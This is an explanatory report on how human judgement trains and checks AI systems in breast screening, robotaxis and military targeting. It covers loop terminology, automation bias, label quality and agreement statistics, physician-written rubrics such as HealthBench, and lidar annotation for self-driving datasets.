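# Human-in-the-loop AI in medicine, autonomous driving and defence: how people's judgements train these systems and check their outputs

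## What "human in the loop" means and where people's judgements enter

"Human in the loop" describes any arrangement in which building or running an automated system requires a person's input. The phrase is common in medicine, the car industry and the armed forces, where it covers very different jobs. It applies to a radiologist who labels data by outlining tumours on old mammograms, so that software can learn to find new ones, and to a soldier who must approve a drone's attack before it happens. Many people also count the test driver who supervises a self-driving car, even though the driver may not touch the wheel for a whole shift.

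*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines the human in the loop broadly, as anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. This fairly describes how people use the phrase, but it does not help much in judging whether a particular person can stop a particular error. The narrower vocabulary of the weapons debate works better for that purpose.

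### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself after launch, so it arguably belongs in the last category.

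The distinction also applies in hospitals and on roads, where the main practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. If a radiologist must sign a report before anyone acts on it, an unread report stays in the queue. But a car with a test driver who only watches keeps going even when the driver stops paying attention.

The US Department of Defense draws the lines differently in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the department classes a weapon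 with a human on the loop as autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted the same overlap in the directive's 2012 version. Human Rights Watch's own category of "fully autonomous weapons" includes those whose human supervisor has too limited a role to matter. Under that definition, the label depends on how well the supervision works, which nobody can determine from a technical specification.

The same machine can also fall into two categories, depending on its operating procedure. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", because the drone can fly an entire mission under supervision. Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts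 that operator in the loop.

A person's approval can also become less meaningful if the situation changes after it is given. The same article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

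Official US statements leave the human's role unclear. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revised US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected change from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI does so "with human monitoring", which is a move from in the loop to on the loop in the terms above. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both can be true if the official meant present practice, or if many decisions do not count as "critical". The Department of Defense's directive requires only that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not that an operator keep constant control.

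### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the present use of "human in the loop" to three lineages. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm when automation goes wrong. One of their sources is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process control but took some examples from the flight deck. In the debate on autonomous weapons, to which *Losing Humanity* belongs, the person authorises an action with grave consequences. In machine learning, the person is a source of information. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as an accurate prediction model at minimum cost, with human knowledge making up for sparse data.

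Each tradition judges human involvement differently. A machine-learning engineer asks how much the model improves for each hour a radiologist spends labelling, while a safety engineer asks how many accidents the person prevented. A military lawyer asks whether an identifiable officer made the decision and knew enough to answer for it. An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an officer who signs every recommendation is clearly responsible for the decisions but doesn't prevent any accidents.

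Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, now have all of these roles at once. A user's click on "approve" is a safety check, an authorisation and possibly training data. The same is true when a radiologist overrides screening software, if the hospital sends her correction to the manufacturer.

### Four points at which judgement enters

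Human judgement first enters a system as **labels**. Before training, people annotate each piece of data with the answer that the model should learn to give. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing data takes up about 80% of scientists' time. Labelling mistakes are harmful because the model learns from wrong labels just as it does from right ones.

**Corrections during training** come next, when people respond to the model's answers instead of to raw data. For example, a test driver corrects the car by taking the wheel when it drifts towards a cyclist, and engineers can use the recording to change how the software handles cyclists.

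Once the system is in use, people check its individual outputs, which is called **output validation**. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. The correction helps that patient but doesn't by itself change the model, which may well make the same error on a similar scan the next day.

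The remaining point where people's judgements enter is the **return of reviewed outputs** to the developer. Gaube and colleagues classify this work as systemic oversight, in which a designer follows results over many cases, notices that performance is drifting and eventually retrains the system. A radiologist's signature then becomes a training label, and the process starts again. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve quickly, so if the developer counts approval as success, retraining favours outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that a reader can skim. The next reviewer then has even less reason to stop and look. They infer this potential loop from research on attention and on training with human feedback, and have not measured it in a working system.

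### A screening clinic, a robotaxi and a military headquarters

In AI-supported breast screening, software scores each mammogram for signs of cancer and marks suspicious areas. A large Swedish trial has tested this arrangement. The human in the loop is a radiologist, who decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. A reading often takes only about a minute, though it isn't urgent. Women who are called back have more imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy, which usually gives an answer within weeks. But a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed goes undetected until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, often more than a year later.

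When a delivery van blocks the lane and a robotaxi's software cannot determine whether to wait or go round, the car sends a question to off-site staff, as Waymo's cars do. A remote worker looks at the camera images and answers, while the car keeps control of its own driving. The worker has seconds, or at most a few minutes, because a passenger and the traffic behind are waiting. Cameras record what happens next, so a bad answer is usually obvious at once, but nobody sees what would have happened if the worker had given the other answer.

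In the military headquarters, software such as the Pentagon's Maven system combines imagery with other intelligence and helps staff to pick out objects to strike. The human in the loop is an officer, often with analysts and a legal adviser at hand, who accepts or rejects each proposal. The officer may have days to decide on a planned strike against a fixed site, but only minutes if the target is moving. Under the doctrine that NDTV describes, AI is expected to shorten the time between detection and attack. The officer may never learn whether a decision was right, because pictures taken after a strike can show that a building has collapsed, but often not who was inside or what they were doing. If the officer rejects a target that really was a weapons store, probably no one will find out.

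### Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and automation bias

Judging any of these checks requires a way to count errors. Suppose software reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. These figures are invented but plausible for screening.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the image | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Software clears the image | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
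| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of women who have cancer, here 60 of 10,000, or 0.6%. *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the software flags, 54 of 60, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears, 9,443 of 9,940, or 95%.

Despite these respectable scores, only 54 of the 551 flags, about one in ten, point to a cancer. Prevalence is so low that the 5% of healthy women flagged in error far outnumber the women correctly flagged. In a clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 900 correct flags and 450 false ones among 10,000 patients, so two flags in three would be right. A hospital therefore cannot tell from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely an alert is to be right for its own patients.

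Only about one in 1,575 of the software's all-clears is wrong, so a radiologist who accepted them all would rarely make a mistake. But she would miss all six cancers that the software missed and her check could have caught.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A radiologist shows this bias if she accepts the software's all-clear despite a visible tumour that she would have reported had she read the image alone. If the tumour is invisible on the image, accepting the all-clear isn't automation bias, because she had no evidence against it. False alarms can also cause the bias, as when a reader takes a harmless shadow for a tumour because the software has marked it. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish the related *anchoring bias*, which makes people more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before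 forming their own.

Filling in such a table requires the true answer for every case. A screening programme can come close to having these answers if it waits long enough, but a military headquarters mostly cannot. Even the prevalence, the share of proposed targets that are genuine, remains an estimate there.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automation bias concerns a single decision, while Bainbridge was interested in what years of automation do to the person who makes such decisions. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator's remaining tasks are to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

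Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer control the process better than a beginner. Failures also tend to happen in abnormal conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs time to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

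Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Where a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The operator has little basis even for that judgement if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

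She recommended that operators practise by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, by using a simulator. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. She argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response instead of a human one, and that engineers should not build it if they cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

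This argument is based on industrial experience and laboratory work, and it predates the systems described here by decades. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already running. This is a good reply for agents, but it doesn't settle how much skill a radiologist loses if she still reads every image herself.

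The argument fits the test driver best, because the driver has seconds to act after hours of inactivity. In screening, the danger grows if software takes over the easy images, because the radiologist then reads the difficult ones with less routine practice. The problem is harder in targeting, where an officer who seldom learns whether a target was genuine can review thousands of recommendations and gain little working knowledge. Bainbridge held that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it was effective.

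## Turning clinicians' judgements into training labels

To label medical data, a team usually writes a labelling guide, picks annotators, tries the guide on a pilot set and measures how well the annotators agree. It then settles the disputed cases and freezes the results as the *reference standard*, the answers treated as correct when scoring the labels or the model. The work is difficult mainly because experienced doctors often give different answers for the same data.

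### From labelling guide to frozen reference standard

The guide sets out where one answer ends and the next begins, and small misunderstandings of it can create a lot of extra work. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. One task was to flag fatty deposits near the centre of vision, a sign of swelling that needs a referral. Under the protocol, specialists were meant to count deposits within one disc diameter (the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye), but some counted those within two. The panel had to reassess every image with possible swelling, and the researchers left the specialists' independent grades for this task out of their later analyses.

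The guide must also define what a single label covers. In the same project, outside graders had given each eye one grade based on three photographs. The developers copied that grade to each photograph, although damage visible in one may not appear in the others.

Choosing annotators means trading expertise against cost. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, cite industry estimates that annotating a large medical dataset costs around a million dollars or more, because qualified physicians have to do it. Some teams use annotators with different levels of expertise. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) describes a project in which two glaucoma specialists and two optometrists together labelled 26 eye conditions. Others use pre-labelling, in which a model proposes each label and a clinician corrects it.

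In the pilot, all the annotators label the same small set independently, and the team rewrites the guide wherever their answers differ. The pilot cases should stay out of the final set, since the annotators have already discussed them. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese test for medical chatbots. It also helps to include a few cases twice without telling the annotators, to check whether each one gives the same label both times.

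The team should freeze the standard before it scores the model. If it reopens only the cases where the model and the standard disagree, it will correct the standard's errors that count against the model but miss the errors they share, so the model's score will rise even though the model has not changed. A frozen standard goes out of date when clinical guidelines change, so the team needs to revise it on a schedule and date each version.

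### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two readers who agree on 80 of 100 scans sound reliable, but they would agree on many scans even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both readers say yes to 20 of 100 scans and no to 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each reader saying yes alone to ten. Observed agreement is therefore 0.80. Each reader says yes to 30 scans and no to 70. If they assigned those answers at random, we would expect both to say yes to 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the scans and no to 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the readers achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

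Kappa also depends on how common the finding is. Suppose the same readers both say yes to only two scans, both say no to 78, and again disagree on 20, with each saying yes to half of those. They still agree on 80 of 100 scans, but each now says yes to only 12, so chance agreement rises to 0.79 and kappa falls to 0.05. A screening programme, where disease is rare, can therefore report a very low kappa for readers who agree as often as those in a specialist clinic. Publishing the full table of answers alongside kappa avoids this confusion.

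Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. For ordered grades, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so confusing mild with severe disease counts four times as much as confusing mild with moderate.

Researchers do not describe these numbers consistently. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale on which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak", while Hisada and colleagues call a kappa of 0.51 between their physicians "substantial".

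### Four ways to fix the correct answer

| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | One reading per case | The reader's slips and habits go straight into the labels |
| Majority vote | Three or more readings per case | Faint signs that most readers overlook |
| Discussion until agreement | Several readings, plus meetings on disputed cases | A forceful colleague sways the rest; nobody discusses unanimous mistakes |
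| Later outcome, such as a biopsy | A medical procedure or years of follow-up | No answer for patients whom nobody tested |

Some teams have two readers and ask a senior colleague to decide when they disagree. This takes less staff time than a meeting, but it leaves the hardest cases to one person's judgement.

Krause and colleagues compared the first three methods on 1,813 photographs from diabetic eye screening. Three retina specialists graded each photograph alone on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most advanced form, then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed. Individually, the specialists had found only 74% to 82% of the cases that the agreed grades classed as moderate or worse disease, with very few false alarms. A majority vote of the three found 88%, missing 25 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease. In 22 of those 25, the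 majority had seen no disease.

These misses had little effect on weighted kappa. The majority vote and the best single specialist both had a kappa of 0.91 against the agreed grades, although the vote missed 12% of the moderate or worse cases and the specialist missed 18%.

The discussions were mostly about small visual details. Dust on a lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and telling a microaneurysm from a small haemorrhage can decide whether an eye is graded mild or moderate. The specialists also refined the definitions of the grades as they worked, and all three said afterwards that they had been more precise than in everyday practice. The agreed grades therefore partly reflect a new, stricter convention. Since the same three people produced both the first grades and the standard, comparing the two cannot prove that discussion brought the grades closer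 to the patient's true condition.

Researchers call this process of resolving disputes adjudication, and it is too slow for a whole training set. The Google team trained its model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and adjudicated only 3,737 others, which it used to choose settings such as image resolution. It measured the model's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC was 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier Google model. But the team had also enlarged the training set, sharpened the images and changed the network, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adjudication.

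The test labels provide a better argument for adjudication. When the team increased the image resolution, the AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but by less than 1% against the majority grades. A team with only majority grades would have had little reason to increase the resolution.

Labelling an image with a later outcome, such as a biopsy result, avoids relying on the people who read the image, but the outcome may depend on other people's judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time, and only 48% for atypia, a borderline abnormality. Outcomes are also missing for many patients. Doctors mostly biopsy women whose mammograms looked suspicious, so a cancer on a mammogram that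 looked normal can enter the dataset as a healthy case. This is a form of *verification bias*, the error that arises when the cases checked for a true answer are not representative of all cases. Following every woman for several years reduces this bias.

When there is no recorded outcome to check against, a model is scored against its labels, so its score can fall even where it is more accurate than they are. In 2025, *Event-Level Identification of Sleep Apnea Using FMCW Radar* reported that physicians tended to mark too much of a recording as abnormal when a sleeper's breathing stopped often. In some of these stretches, the model's estimate seemed closer to the true breathing pattern than the physicians' labels it was trained on. The model's developers made this judgement themselves, so an independent reading of the recordings would make it more convincing.

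### Estimating annotators' errors without a known answer

When outcomes are missing and meetings cost too much, a team can estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of everyone's answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. For a yes-or-no question, their model gives each annotator a sensitivity and a specificity. Nobody knows the true answers, so the computation alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the error rates:

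1. Take the share of yes votes as the provisional answer. A case with two yes votes out of three starts as two-thirds yes.
2. Treat these answers as true, and calculate how often each annotator departs from them and how common the finding is.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of a yes for each case, which gives reliable annotators more weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

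Suppose the method estimates that prevalence is 20%, that reader A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and that B and C each have 60% and 80%. On one scan, A says yes and the other two say no, so a majority vote would label it healthy. If the disease is present, the probability of this pattern is 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.144. If it is absent, the probability is 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.0128. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.0288 and 0.0102, so the scan has about a 74% chance of showing disease.

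The method assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. Lens dust breaks this assumption because it can mislead all three readers at once, and the model then treats their shared mistake as the correct answer. The method also needs at least three readers unless the team adds further assumptions. With two readers and a yes-or-no question, the data contain only three independent proportions, which cannot determine the five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each reader). The basic version also assumes that all cases with the same true answer are equally hard.

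### Eleven consultants and eleven conflicting models

Sylolypavan and colleagues examined what happens if a hospital skips all this and trains a model on one expert's judgements. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset. Half of these records came from patients who left the unit alive within the hour, and half from patients who died within the hour.

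The models often disagreed, with kappa between pairs ranging from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaging 0.255. They agreed somewhat more about the patients who died than about those who went home. Much of the disagreement came from the consultants' grading habits. Consultant 8 had given the middle grade, C, to 22 of the 60 records and E to one, while consultant 2 had given C to two and E to six. Their models reproduced these patterns on the new patients. Yet both consultants seem to have applied their own rules consistently, because their models predicted their grades well.

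Training a model on the majority vote of all eleven consultants did not help, and the model's F1 score (here roughly the share of correct answers) was 0.254. When the researchers took the majority vote only of consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438. They conclude that a team should test how well a model can learn each expert's labels before seeking a consensus.

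This recommendation needs more evidence. The researchers counted A as a prediction of discharge and E as a prediction of death, so every B, C or D counted as wrong, and a model trained on a consultant who avoided extreme grades was bound to score badly. Guessing at random between the two outcomes would have been right half the time, which is better than either consensus model. Selecting for learnability may also favour experts with simple rules over experts with good ones. The conflict between the models doesn't depend on this scoring, and it matters more to a hospital that plans to rely on a single senior doctor's labels.

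### HealthBench and physician-written rubrics

A grade from A to E works for a patient record but not for a chatbot's answer to a worried parent, since many different answers can be good. In the newer approach, a doctor writes a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain and the mistakes it should avoid. A grader then checks any answer against the list.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that they wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including negative points, divided by the sum of all the positive points available.

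A hypothetical rubric for chest pain gives ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance, five for advising against driving and three for plain language, and deducts eight for suggesting an antacid first. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but omits the advice about driving scores 13 out of 18, or 0.72. If it also suggests an antacid first, it scores 5 out of 18, or 0.28. A model's overall score is the average across conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

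HealthBench's point values are judgements, and *GAPS* (2025) objects that they have no clear rationale or formal link to medical evidence. It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines. This would make each criterion traceable to its source, though guidelines contain little about how to talk to a frightened patient.

Hisada and colleagues found more basic faults when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid advice, and one rubric both awarded seven points and deducted ten for stopping the same medicine. For the adaptation, a language model wrote the first drafts. A specialist then accepted, rewrote or deleted each item, and two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing who or what had written it.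 A panel that included physicians settled the disputes.

Their work also shows how much a rubric depends on where it comes from. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met that criterion, but 48 did once it was changed to require Japan's emergency number (119).

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional (2026), which tests answers given to clinicians rather than to the public. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between physicians and chatbots. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the scoring adjusts for answer length because length can influence automated grading. The Chinese *ClinConsensus* uses 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number, so a model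 can't raise its average with answers that meet only a few criteria.

### How well automatic graders match doctors

Doctors cannot grade every answer from every new model, so another language model usually applies the rubric. HealthBench used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To test GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians on whether particular answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that agreement between the model and the physicians fell in the same range.

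A poor grader can still score well on such figures. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in this dataset as met, so a program that always answered "met" would match about 77% of their judgements. *MAM-AI* (2026) tested five automatic graders on 6,853 items that physicians had labelled. It reports agreement separately for the criteria that physicians marked as met and as not met, because a lenient grader does well on the first group but badly on the second.

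More recent automatic graders appear to beat doctors, but the comparison is uneven. In tests by Hisada and colleagues, the best of nine graders reached a kappa of 0.70 against adjudicated labels, while physicians reached only 0.51 against each other. Mistakes by either physician lowered their agreement, whereas adjudication had already removed many such mistakes from the labels used to score the graders. A fair comparison would score each physician against labels adjudicated by other physicians.

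An automatic grader can also do well on average but fail on some criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five such graders with clinicians, in which the best grader reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several graders into a jury improved agreement only slightly. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a grader separately for each criterion, because a grader that recognises a complete answer may still misjudge whether the treatment is safe.

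### Noise to remove or information to keep

The methods above mostly aim to turn several opinions into one answer. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein defend that aim in *Noise* (2021), where they treat variation between judgements that should be identical as a kind of error. Some doctors are consistently stricter than others, some react differently to particular cases, and the same doctor may answer differently on another day. The eye-screening results support this view. Krause and colleagues examined 193 photographs on which a group of ophthalmologists had differed from the specialists' agreed grade. The most common cause was a microaneurysm that the ophthalmologists had missed, and there is no benefit in keeping that kind of mistake in the labels.

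Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that there is often no single correct label, and that disagreement between annotators can reveal ambiguous material or vague instructions. If a team reduces a split panel to one answer, it can no longer tell whether a model that gives a different answer is wrong or matches the minority's answer. The two Glasgow consultants with opposite habits make it hard to justify removing all variation, since each was consistent and neither was obviously mistaken.

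Borgohain and Mariathas tested why physicians disagree in HealthBench, where they split on 22.5% of the items. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular combination of case, answer and physician, or from chance. This suggests that removing unreliable physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Excluding the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

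They then used tags from a separate group of physicians that recorded why a conversation was uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of items where information was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Doctors can evidently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well. These results suggest that adding missing information and clarifying the question is better than averaging physicians' differing judgements or preserving them, although the tags explain only about 3% of the variation.

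The data cannot settle the rest of the dispute. About 94% of the items had just two graders, so most disagreements are ties, and no physician graded the same item twice. The lack of repeat grading matters because a doctor's dissent is worth keeping only if she would grade the item the same way again. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reviewed a case of atypia twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

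A clinic deciding whether to recall a patient still needs one answer, and adjudication is the best way to get it when no outcome is available. But the team can also store every annotator's original label with almost no extra work, as Hisada and colleagues did with their physicians' revisions and reasons. Developers can then train on the adjudicated label, or on the share of votes for each label if they want the model's confidence to reflect how divided the doctors were.

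## Labelling road scenes and rating driving behaviour

Annotators for self-driving systems mark each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in a recording. They also score what a car did or might have done, or write down the reason for it. Twenty seconds of driving on a busy street can need thousands of labels, whereas a clinician labelling a scan usually gives one answer per image.

### Boxes and tracks

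Many self-driving cars carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. An annotator fits a box around each object's points. Seven numbers describe the box: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces. The laser reaches only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so annotators often fill in a standard size for the rest.

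Each object also gets a class, such as vehicle or pedestrian, and an identity number that stays the same in every frame. The boxes that share a number form the object's *track*, which engineers use to work out its speed and to train software that predicts its movements. Recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection from the robotaxi company, last about 20 seconds at ten frames a second, so a parked car that stays in view throughout needs about 200 boxes.

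### Intersection over union

To decide whether a box is good enough, researchers compare it with the reference box using *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = volume inside both boxes / volume inside at least one of them

Suppose a car's reference box is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and a model's box has the right size and direction but sits half a metre too far forward. Seen from above, the boxes share 3.5 × 2 = 7 square metres and together cover 8 + 8 − 7 = 9 square metres, so the IoU is 7/9, or 0.78. The heights are equal and cancel out. If the box sits a metre too far forward, the IoU falls to 6/10, or 0.60. A common rule counts a vehicle as found if the IoU is at least 0.7, and a stricter rule requires 0.8. The box that is half a metre off passes only the common rule, and the box that is a metre off fails both.

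The same error lowers IoU more for small objects. A shift of 25 centimetres reduces the car's IoU to 0.88, but reduces it to 0.5 for a pedestrian whose box is 75 centimetres square. Researchers therefore usually set a lower threshold for pedestrians.

The usual summary score, *average precision* (AP), builds on this test. Researchers rank a model's boxes by confidence score and work down the list. At each box they calculate precision, the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects found so far (also called sensitivity). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. This report gives it on a scale from 0 to 100.

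### Offline labelling with later frames

Software that labels a recorded drive can use later frames, which software driving a car doesn't have. When a van disappears behind a bus, a program tracking it live must either end the van's track or predict where the van is going, and if the van reappears somewhere else, the track breaks in two. Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *MotionSync* that a person then has to repair the label, and that the worst few per cent of tracks determine the cost. Their program, developed at the chipmaker Qualcomm, uses the van's later positions to fill the gap, after checking that the acceleration this implies is physically possible.

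Waymo's version of offline labelling, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, works in four steps:

1. A detector proposes boxes in every frame.
2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
3. A simple classifier separates stationary objects from moving ones, which it does correctly for over 99% of vehicles.
4. For a stationary object, the software merges the points from all frames and fits one box. For a moving object, it refines the box in each frame using the points and boxes before and after.

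A person can then correct the result, or developers can train on it directly. Detecting, tracking and then refining is still the normal sequence, according to *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026). Using more frames helps most with placing boxes precisely. When Qi and colleagues refined the boxes using the whole track instead of one frame, the share of moving vehicles' boxes that passed the strict 0.8 test rose from 58% to 66%.

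They also asked three experienced labellers to redo five recordings. The people averaged an AP of 86.5 for vehicles against the published labels, and the software 85.4. The people's lead under the strict test, 60.5 to 56.9, came mostly from the software's errors in height. This was a company's test of its own product on less than two minutes of driving, so it is only weak evidence that the software is about as good as a person. *DetZero* (2023) claims that a later system beat the average human labeller, but it says the human labels were based on single frames, while the software had the whole sequence.

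Savings in labour are better documented. A detector trained on human labels for all of Waymo's training recordings reached an average precision of 71.2. With human labels for a tenth of the recordings, it reached 64.3, and adding automatic labels for the rest raised this to 70.0. Ahuja and colleagues, who worked outside Waymo but used its public data, report that combining 25% human labels with automatic ones gave 96.9% of the accuracy of full human labelling.

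An average can hide objects that the automatic labels miss. *DetZero* reports fewer pedestrians in its automatic labels than in the human ones, and the missing pedestrians included hard, distant cases. Later frames don't help if the sensor never gets a clear view of the object. Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026), in *Drones as Annotators*, attribute this problem to the single ground-level viewpoint and add a drone that films the traffic from above. Without a second viewpoint, a person checking automatic labels should adjust the existing boxes and also search the camera images for objects that have no box.

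### Label errors in public driving datasets

People miss objects too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four public image collections, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Two of the collections show street scenes. Re-annotation added 5.1% more objects to Cityscapes and 60% more to KITTI, a widely used driving dataset from 2012.

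The KITTI figure needs careful interpretation because it includes regions that the dataset's creators had deliberately marked as "don't care". Under the loosest definition, the original labels missed 22,710 objects. That number fell to 961 when the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was at least 80% certain according to the annotators. Most of the missing objects were therefore small or ambiguous.

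Even so, the choice of labels greatly affected the scores. YOLOv8-L, a standard detector, fell from an AP of 74.7 on KITTI's original labels to 26.7 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This moved it from fourth of six models to first on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues call model rankings "largely stable" across their datasets. The likely reason for these changes is that detectors trained on KITTI had learned to ignore whatever its annotators ignored. A high score on the original labels therefore partly reflects how well a detector copies the annotators' choices.

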